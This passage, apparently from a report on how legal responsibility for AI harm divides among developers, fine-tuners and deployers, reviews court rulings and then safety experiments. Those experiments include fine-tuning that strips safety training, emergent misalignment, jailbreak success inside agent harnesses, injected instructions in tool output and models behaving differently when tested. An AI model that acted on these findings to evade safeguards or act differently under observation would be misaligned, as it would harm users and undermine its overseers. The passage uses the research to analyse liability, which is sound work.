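The effect of these percentages depends on the state. Suppose a jury awards the patient $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the chain, 25 percent to the fine-tuner and 15 percent to the developer, and the fine-tuner is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the chain or the developer. Florida has largely abolished that rule, so a patient there would normally lose the fine-tuner's $250,000 share. Florida juries can also assign fault to a company that isn't in the lawsuit, which gives a deployer a good reason to blame a developer the patient never sued.

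### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could fly first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees. This small-claims decision is final but doesn't bind other courts.

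The tribunal relied on the facts that Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service, and so owed Moffatt reasonable care, and that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada couldn't explain why a customer should trust one part of the site over another. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as, in effect, a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "remarkable".

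Air Canada was the only respondent, and it did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The tribunal therefore had no reason to ask whether another company had built it, or to compare that company's control with the airline's. An airline employee had told Moffatt that the company would update the chatbot, which suggests that Air Canada could at least get it changed, but the tribunal did not rely on this in its ruling.

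In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) uses the case to illustrate a broader principle, that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, Schneier argues, businesses would have an incentive to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software to escape responsibility for mistakes. This is a good argument for letting customers claim against the deployer, but it doesn't settle whether the deployer can then recover money from its supplier.

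### A vendor that screens job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him revise it (Proskauer, *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*). In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the court allowed part of the revised complaint to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

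Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. It doesn't matter how the vendor carries out the function, or whether a person or a program does the work. This differs from the right-to-control test, under which close supervision by the customer creates responsibility. Mobley hadn't alleged that Workday's customers tightly controlled its tools, and that helped the claim, because holding Workday liable wouldn't merely duplicate the employers' liability.

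Two pieces of evidence supported the claim that employers had delegated decisions to Workday. Its website advertised that its software could automatically reject candidates or move them forward, and Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out applicants over forty. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. A developer that supplies only a general-purpose model probably falls between the two, and moves closer to Workday if it sells a tool for ranking applicants.

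Workday also objected that its tools worked differently for each employer, so there was no single practice to challenge. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component, since many employers in different industries had rejected Mobley and all of them used Workday's platform. Figures for comparable applicants who succeeded would strengthen this inference, but Mobley didn't yet have to provide them. An investigator could reason the same way about the pharmacy. If ten unrelated deployers see the same dosing error, the model they share is a more likely source than ten separate system prompts.

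The court dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it intended to discriminate. None of the employers was a defendant, so the court did not divide responsibility between them and Workday. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other older applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### A supplier of technology and computing power

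Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed, assuming the alleged facts were true.

According to the complaint, the founders developed the language model LaMDA while working at Google. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. From May 2023, Google's cloud business supplied the specialised processors that ran the app's model. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired the founders. The deal and the rehiring came after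 Sewell's death, so they can't show that Google could have prevented it.

The court distinguished supplying a component from publishing an idea. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the court let the claim proceed because Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development.

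The alleged cloud services supported two of Garcia's claims:

- **Integration.** Garcia alleged that the product couldn't have existed without Google's processors. The court found that this level of involvement supported the claim that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.
- **Aiding and abetting.** This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Routine services don't count as such help, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. Research by Google's employees on the dangers of its models supported the inference that it knew the app was defective.

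The reasoning on integration is open to question because a company that supplies processors can stop a product by withdrawing them without having helped design it. Garcia blamed the app's design, including the characters' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks. A trial would have had to establish whether anyone at Google had a say in these features. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

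The ruling also made control part of the duty of care. Under Florida law, a company that creates a foreseeable risk owes a duty to reduce that risk only if it is in a position to control it. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody or control of Sewell. The court still found a duty, because the defendants had created a risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. It reached this conclusion for all the defendants together, without asking what each could have changed.

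Garcia also alleged that characters designed by users still depended mainly on the company's programming and training data, despite the user's description. The same dispute would arise between a developer and a deployer that writes a system prompt. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question and no court divided fault between Character Technologies and Google.

### Google's summaries in German courts

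German courts have considered similar facts, though Germany isn't a common-law country. In early 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described two Munich publishing companies as known for dubious practices and connected them with businesses they had nothing to do with. On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

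An injunction of this kind doesn't require fault, so the court didn't decide whether Google had been careless, and it awarded no compensation. It held that the summaries were Google's own statements rather than a display of other people's, because they used their own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. It also reasoned that Google was responsible for the results because only Google could influence the AI service and its algorithms.

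The court found that Google could have compared the summaries with the linked pages but didn't, even after the publishers complained. It thus treated Google's unused ability to check the summaries as relevant, but did not decide whether Google had a duty to check them before a complaint.

Google was both developer and deployer, so the court didn't need to separate the roles. If an online shop had built the same feature on a rented model, the shop would have decided whether to offer it and the model's developer would have controlled most of the algorithm, so the reasoning that Google alone had influence wouldn't work against either company. The court ordered Google to bear 80 percent of the court costs and each publisher 10 percent, but this split reflects how much of the publishers' application succeeded, not shares of fault.

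Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume company's application over AI-generated texts that pointed users to cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that every statement in them linked to a matching search result. The court therefore treated the texts as a search format and held that Google hadn't used the company's trademarks in its own advertising. Google presumably had similar technical control over its summaries in both cases. The results differed because the legal claims differed and because the Munich summaries went beyond their sources.

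A 2025 Munich copyright judgment addresses control more directly. According to the editorial summary in Bavaria's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the operators of a language model are liable for infringing outputs because they control the infringing act. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts aren't enough. The database lists an appeal. If courts applied the same idea to supply chains, a deployer might take over control from the developer by writing a long and unusual system prompt, but not by asking the model an ordinary question.

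### American statutes and bills

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, which covers all three companies in the pharmacy case, but it doesn't rank their responsibility. Each can still dispute causation or foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The pharmacy chain, for example, could argue that the developer's training caused the error, but not that the model acted on its own. Utah's 2024 AI law has a narrower rule that stops a business from defending itself in a consumer protection case by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement.

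The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, does rank the companies. As introduced, the bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Changing the weights, as a fine-tuner might, is an obvious candidate for substantial modification. The pharmacy chain is a harder case, because it changed no weights and used the model as intended, yet it alone allowed orders without a pharmacist's approval. If that isn't a substantial modification, the patient would have to sue the chain under ordinary negligence law.

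In October 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, including for cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

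For now, American claims, including California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, depend mostly on existing law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes that suit as a test of whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Negligence law may not suit some of these cases. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether it is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an AI agent will harm outsiders.

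### What so few rulings can establish

None of the four courts divided responsibility between companies, and most had no opportunity to. Claimants choose whom to sue, and they tend to pick a company they dealt with or one that can pay. Air Canada's chatbot supplier, if it had one, was not a party to the case, and neither were Workday's customers. Only Garcia's lawsuit named two companies in the same chain as defendants. The rulings are therefore better evidence of what makes a company answerable at all than of how its control compares with another's.

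The evidence was also much less technical than the question of control. The tribunal in Moffatt's case relied on a screenshot, and Judge Lin relied on an advertisement and the timing of an email. The Munich court compared a paragraph of text with the pages it linked to. No judge examined weights, training data, a system prompt or a log of tool calls. Outsiders can obtain screenshots and emails before a lawsuit begins, but technical records usually stay with the companies until a court orders disclosure. In two of the four cases, the main rulings came before that stage.

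None of the cases involved a separate fine-tuner or a downloaded model. The nearest guidance is the Florida court's view that publishing technology doesn't make a company the supplier of a component. A developer of downloadable weights might rely on that view, but weights are a working part that others can run unchanged, so a court could easily see them as a component.

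## Experiments that change one party's contribution at a time

The courts' evidence of control was mostly screenshots, emails and advertisements. Someone with access to the system itself could run the replacement test, which checks whether harm becomes rarer when one party's contribution is swapped for a careful alternative. The tester runs the same task many times with the original system, runs it again after the swap and compares the harm rates.

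### The formula and the problem of interaction

Let h(F, P) be the harm rate with the fine-tuner's actual training F and the pharmacy chain's actual system prompt P, and let F* and P* be careful alternatives. The two effects are then:

- Effect of the fine-tuning = h(F, P) − h(F*, P)
- Effect of the prompt = h(F, P) − h(F, P*)

Suppose a tester replays the pharmacy's orders with every combination and counts the wrong doses per 100 orders:

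| | Careful prompt | Actual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Careful fine-tuning | 1 | 2 |
| Actual fine-tuning | 2 | 12 |

Replacing either the fine-tuning or the prompt prevents 10 of the system's 12 errors, leaving 2. Replacing both prevents 11, leaving 1. The separate effects add up to 20 because both include the 9 errors (12 − 2 − 2 + 1) that occur only when the actual fine-tuning is combined with the actual prompt. Either company could have prevented those 9 by itself. Dividing them between the companies requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages each party's effect over all the combinations.

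Interaction between contributions can also hide an effect. If the system made 12 errors with either company's careless contribution and still 12 with both, replacing only one of the two careless contributions with a careful one would leave the count at 12, and each company would appear harmless. Testers therefore need results for all four combinations of careful and careless contributions, or eight with a third company.

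The parties' contributions also interact in real systems. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) varied the system prompt and the user's prompt separately and measured what share of real threats a model caught. With neutral wording in both, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8 percent. A security-minded user prompt raised this to 67.4 percent, and a security-minded system prompt raised it to 98.5 percent. With both security-minded prompts, the model caught 85.7 percent, less than with the security-minded system prompt alone. Adding the two separate gains to the neutral baseline would have given an impossible 113 percent.

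A model can catch more threats simply by raising the alarm more often, so even the 98.5 percent figure needs careful interpretation. A pharmacy assistant that questioned every order, for example, would catch every wrong dose. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that a prompt mostly changes how readily a model refuses or complies, and has less effect on its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A replacement test should therefore count both the harm that the careful alternative prevents and the harmless tasks it spoils.

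### Small training sets that weakened safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat from its downloadable weights. They sent each model 330 requests that broke the two companies' usage policies and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

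| Training set | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents. Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt within each row the same before and after training, so the training alone explains the change. The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

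Both models are now obsolete, and current ones should not be expected to show the same rates. The study is still useful because it shows how much the measured effect of fine-tuning depends on which careful alternative it is compared with. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca raised the harm rate by 26 points compared with no fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues mixed 500 examples of safe refusals into the same dataset, the rate after training was 19.7 percent instead of 31.8 percent, so omitting this precaution added only 12 points. The injured patient's lawyer would prefer the 26-point figure, but a careful company might well have fine-tuned the model too, so the 12-point figure is closer to what a fault test needs.

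The experiment also provides evidence about the host's control. OpenAI's screening of training data at the time didn't stop any of these jobs. But OpenAI could have detected the dataset of 100 harmful examples, because its own model, GPT-4, gave all of them the highest harm score when the researchers asked it to judge them. Better screening would have helped less with Alpaca and Dolly, which contain nothing obviously objectionable, or with another set of ten examples that GPT-4 didn't flag and that still raised the harm rate from 0 to 87.3 percent.

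### Changes far outside the training task

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on others. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests two comparison groups of models from the original experiment. One group was trained to answer the same requests with secure code. The other was trained to give the same insecure code, but to users who said they wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither group became broadly misaligned in the original tests, which suggested that training on insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the requests gave no legitimate reason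 for it.

GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples still behaved well when Dubiński and colleagues asked ordinary questions. When they reworded the same questions to resemble a teaching request, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so nearly all the misaligned answers came from combining training on the teaching examples with the teaching-like wording. GPT-4o, trained on the same teaching examples, gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time.

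A system prompt had a larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. Without a system prompt, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. With a system prompt that only told the model to format its answer like code, 22.3 percent were. Replacing either the training or the prompt would have removed almost all of this harm, so a replacement test attributes the same 22 points, approximately, to both the fine-tuner and the deployer. But the fine-tuner chose the training data and could have tested the model with coding prompts, while the deployer wrote an innocent formatting instruction and, unless it knew about the data, had no reason to suspect that the instruction would cause harm.

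Such a model can be partly repaired. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The misaligned share under the formatting prompt fell to 0.41 percent, while standard tests detected almost no misalignment. Whoever runs the model may also be able to intervene without retraining. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, raising its misaligned rate from 0 to 40.7 percent. Adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran lowered the rate to 21–24 percent.

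The same training data can have very different effects on different developers' models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. Their measure compares the increase in bad behaviour with the largest increase possible:

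shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent has a shift of 0.5. Averaged over the datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. The comparison models hardly changed, so the bad answers in the training data caused the shift, rather than fine-tuning itself.

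Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen looks safer because their fine-tuning method reaches fewer parts of its unusual architecture, so this result is weak evidence that the developer made a safer model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of the developer's influence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They could predict how well a model would behave on particular questions after fine-tuning from its internal activity on those questions beforehand. So some of the outcome depends on what the developer supplied, although this doesn't identify any decision the developer should have made differently.

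The phenomenon is also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length explained much of why a few good examples corrected a misaligned model almost at once. The correction largely disappeared once the researchers made the answers similar in length. A tester who replaces the pharmacists' conversations with safer ones should therefore match their length and format, or the test may measure the effect of those differences instead.

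### Training data that makes later changes harder

Testing a developer's contribution is expensive because it usually means training the model twice. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on the full data. For another, the researchers removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered model did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about such threats and about as well on other subjects.

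The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 training steps. The models remained resistant, whereas earlier safeguards added after training usually failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled a safeguard that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model after training. The developer's earlier choice can thus determine whether a safeguard survives changes made by a well-meaning fine-tuner like the one in the pharmacy case.

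Filtering training data limits what a model knows much more effectively than it changes the model's habits. O'Brien and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering out toxic text didn't reliably stop models from producing it. Filtering wouldn't fix the pharmacy's dosing error either, since a model that knows less about medicine will probably make more mistakes. Filtering to limit knowledge also works beyond language models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), removing viral proteins from the training data mainly harmed performance on virus-related tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

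Developers can also suppress dangerous knowledge during training, in addition to filtering it out of the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals, also trained the model to be worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers the model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At about one billion parameters, it needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, roughly 20 times as many, compared with only 3 times as many in their smallest model.

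Researchers disagree about how durable filtering is. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that filtering's measured advantage can vanish or reverse under a different test set-up. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that undid each model's protection fastest, but their ratio could also depend on the set-up. A developer that filtered its data can claim to have made one known route harder, but it can't yet say how much harder it made every route.

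### What the experiments imply for compute

These experiments can be set against the AI Act's one-third rule, because a modification's share of the original training tokens is roughly its share of the computing power:

| Experiment | Further training | Share of original training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens | about 0.0005% | Model predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered one |
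| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | about 0.01% | Same |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 305 million tokens | about 0.06% | Model still resists learning the removed knowledge |

All three runs are far below the one-third threshold, and even the longest would have to be 600 times larger to reach it. The experiments used different models, subjects and measures, so the rows can't be ranked on a single scale, but the longest run achieved the least. The amount of computing power a modifier used doesn't show how much the model changed, which depends on the training examples and on what the developer did beforehand.

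Improving a model's abilities can be cheap too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a review of techniques for improving finished models. Most of them raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Williams and colleagues propose combining specific criteria, which can include a compute limit, with general ones, such as whether the modifier has reason to believe it has made the model unacceptably risky.

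An alternative to a compute limit is to run the same tests on the model before and after the modification, but the choice of tests is then critical. Much research on emergent misalignment relies on eight standard questions. In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on those questions across the eight models, even though their discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. A modification could therefore pass a short test even though it changed the behaviour that later injured someone.

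### System prompts and the order of instructions

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by reading screens. With extended reasoning switched off, a DeepSeek model took the harmful action in 77.6 percent of runs. Adding a rule to the system prompt that told the agent not to take such actions reduced this to 55.5 percent. With extended reasoning switched on, the rule reduced the rate from about 50 percent to 28.3 percent. The rule also reduced success on harmless tasks, by 5.4 points with extended reasoning off and 2.7 points with it on.

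A deployer that left out the rule would have missed a reduction of about 22 points in harmful actions to avoid a fairly small loss of usefulness. But most of the harm remained with the rule in place, so much also depended on factors other than the deployer's wording. Switching on extended reasoning, without any new rule, reduced harmful actions by about 28 points, so an investigator who read only the prompt would miss the setting with the larger effect.

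The effect of a system prompt is hard to isolate. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested every combination of permissive or restrictive system prompts and familiar or new attacks, in 4,000 trials on five models. In two models, the effect of the prompt visibly depended on the attack. The other three made too few of the relevant tool calls for any interaction to show. The restrictive system prompt also came with a different user request, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the deployer's words from that of the user's.

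The effect of a deployer's instructions also depends on how the developer has trained the model to rank instructions from different sources. OpenAI's published ranking puts its own root and system rules first, then instructions from "developers" (its term for business customers, so this is the deployer's level), then the user's. By default, text returned by tools has no authority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that Anthropic's ranking for Claude is similar but explicitly not strict.

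Models don't always follow these rankings. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models gave a user's request more weight than the system prompt that should have overruled it. These tests measure how well a deployer's instructions hold against a user, but they provide much less evidence about whether the developer's rules hold against a deployer. Tests of realistic tool use are also lacking. Among the earlier benchmarks that *IH-Benchmark* (2026) reviews, one covers text returned by tools, but its designers scripted the tool calls in advance, so the model never chose an action itself.

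One experiment by Qi and colleagues sets a developer against a deployer, though with an old model. They gave the original GPT-3.5 Turbo a system prompt demanding complete obedience, and it never gave the worst kind of answer to their harmful requests. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the same model with the same prompt gave that kind of answer 87.3 percent of the time. In this experiment, OpenAI's safety training kept the developer in control when the other party could only write instructions, but not when that party could change the weights, even though OpenAI hosted the fine-tuning.

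### Tools, human approval and monitoring

An agent harness is software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, instructions and often a memory. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models on the same harmful requests with and without harnesses built for scientific work. An automated attack that adapts to the model's answers succeeded on 2 percent of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38 to 60 percent when the model ran in a harness. The rate rose from 10 percent to between 28 and 66 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna, and from 2 percent to between 8 and 30 percent for the newer GPT-6-Luna. The harnesses' effects varied more when the requests were made plainly, without the attack. Some harnesses increased harmful compliance, while one called STELLA left it about the same or slightly lower for all four models compared.

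The company that chooses the harness therefore has considerable control, and a developer's safety results for the bare model may not carry over to the finished agent. But a harness changes the instructions, tools and flow of information together, so these figures don't measure the effect of tool access alone.

*Deep Ignorance* comes closer to isolating what a search tool contributes. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, much as a search tool would. The models then answered well, although they had never learned the material. A deployer could therefore undo much of the benefit of the developer's filtering by giving the model a search tool, without changing the weights. As in the pharmacy table, each company's contribution depends on the other's.

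When an experiment changes only the model inside an agent, a harm rate of zero can mean that the new model is safer, or only that it took another path through the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) hid malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools. After Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-4o-mini, the attacks never succeeded. Claude resisted the instructions in some runs but never reached them in others.

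None of these results isolates the effect of human approval, narrower permissions or monitoring, but those effects can be partly calculated. If a system would take h harmful actions per 100 and a reviewer stops a share c of them, h × (1 − c) remain. With 12 wrong orders per 100, a pharmacist who catches 80 percent leaves 2.4, while a hurried one who catches 30 percent leaves 8.4. A tester would have to measure c with real pharmacists under their normal workload, because it can't be determined from the number of orders they approve.

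The same formula applies to monitoring that can block an order. If the monitoring only sends an alert after the order has gone out, c is zero for the first patient, although the alert may protect the next. The effect of narrower permissions is easier to predict. If the ordering software rejects any dose above a set maximum, it stops every overdose above that limit but no errors below it. Because the software enforces the limit, it holds even when the model breaks a rule in its prompt, as happened in most of the harmful runs in *SEAM*.

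### From an average effect to one injury

An investigator usually wants to know what caused one particular wrong order, but rerunning that order once provides very little evidence. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) took 152 cases in which an agent running Claude 4.5 Haiku had behaved harmfully and reran each one five times without changes. Harm occurred in 57.6 percent of the reruns. So if an investigator replaces the system prompt and the next run is harmless, the old prompt might have produced a harmless run too.

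Five clean runs are better evidence, though weaker than they seem. If every case had a 57.6 percent chance of harm in each run, about 1 percent of cases would produce no harm in five reruns. The actual figure was 12.5 percent, because some cases fail much less often than others. *SEAM* reported similar noise across two runs of its whole test. The overall rates barely moved, but with extended reasoning on, nearly one in five individual results changed.

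The remedy is to rerun the actual order many times in every combination. If the error rates are 12 and 2 percent, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way with 100 runs of each version, and about 2 with 1,000. If the rates hold up and careful fine-tuning never causes an error that the original training would have avoided, it would have prevented 10 of every 12 wrong orders, or 83 percent. It is impossible to tell from this average whether the patient's order was one of those 10 or one of the other two, but a log showing that the model relied on a phrase from the pharmacists' conversations could help to decide.

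Reruns also take place outside the conditions that produced the harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might recommend doses more carefully in a test than in a pharmacy. Most of the harm rates above come from AI judges scoring text, and no person acted on the answers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used a more realistic design, with 10,101 participants across nine studies. The researchers varied the model's system prompt and measured both how often it used manipulative techniques and whether people changed their decisions. Whether people changed their decisions matters more for liability, because a manipulative answer does not cause injury if nobody believes it.

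Documented cases from real use could fill some of this gap, but Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of a modified model causing concrete harm. They suggest one reason may be that it is difficult to link harm directly to the modification.

Replacement tests will also produce the most evidence about deployers and the least about developers, whatever control each of them had, because deployers' contributions take the least time and money to replace and developers' take the most. A tester can swap a system prompt in minutes and repeat a small fine-tuning job in hours if the base model is still available, but nobody will repeat a large model's original training to explain one pharmacy order. Testers would be wise to repeat the fine-tuning several times, because Dubiński and colleagues found that identical training with different random starting points could produce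 very different models.

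## Methods for tracing an output to a model, a modification or an action

A tester can run a replacement test only after identifying the model, modification and action to replace. The companies' own records often identify them, but those records can be missing or wrong, or a company may not want to share them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, and that the site doesn't verify the parents that are listed.

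Suppose the pharmacy's fine-tuner claims to have trained its model from scratch, but the injured patient suspects that the fine-tuner adapted the developer's model and inherited its dosing error. A provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another, can help settle the dispute. Which tests are available depends on whether the patient's expert can read the model's weights or can only send it questions.

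### Comparing two models' answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only the ability to query both models. It relies on the tendency of a fine-tuned model to keep answering like its parent. The tester works through five steps:

1. Draw a set of short random prompts that have no obvious next word. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
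2. Send every prompt to the suspect model and the possible parent, and record the first token of each answer. The share of prompts on which the two tokens match is μ.
3. Repeat this with several control models, which do similar work but can't be the suspect's ancestors. Their shares of matches with the suspect are μ₁, μ₂ and so on.
4. For each control i, test the null hypothesis μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the suspect resembles the possible parent no more than it resembles that control. The result is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.
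5. Sort the p-values. With m controls, compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Conclude that the suspect derives from the possible parent only if every p-value is below its threshold.

Suppose the expert uses 1,000 prompts, and the pharmacy model matches the developer's model on 42 percent of them and matches three controls on 35, 30 and 28 percent. The comparison with the closest control gives a p-value of about 0.0006 and the other two give smaller ones, so all three comparisons pass. If the pharmacy model had matched the closest control on 40 percent, the p-value would have been about 0.18, and the expert would not have linked the pharmacy model to the developer's.

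The 5 percent threshold limits errors caused by an unlucky draw of prompts, but not errors caused by mistaking resemblance for descent. Two companies that independently train models on similar medical text may get models that give similar answers, and using more prompts makes this problem worse because the test can then detect fainter resemblances. On the more varied of the two benchmarks that Nikolić and colleagues built, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of derived models that the test found from 56 to 77 percent, but reduced the share of its positive findings that were correct from 95 to 92 percent.

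The choice of controls matters even more. With four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 percent of the positive findings on that benchmark were correct. An expert in the pharmacy case would therefore need other medical models as controls, not just popular general ones. With full sets of controls and 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the positive findings were correct, and the test detected 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for much larger ones.

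*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) later applied the test to 770 pairs of models, where it did far worse. When allowed to flag 1 percent of the unrelated pairs, it found only 19 percent of the related ones. This was mainly because some models received raw text while others received the same text in a chat format, which changed how they began their answers. When every model received raw text, the test separated related from unrelated pairs very well.

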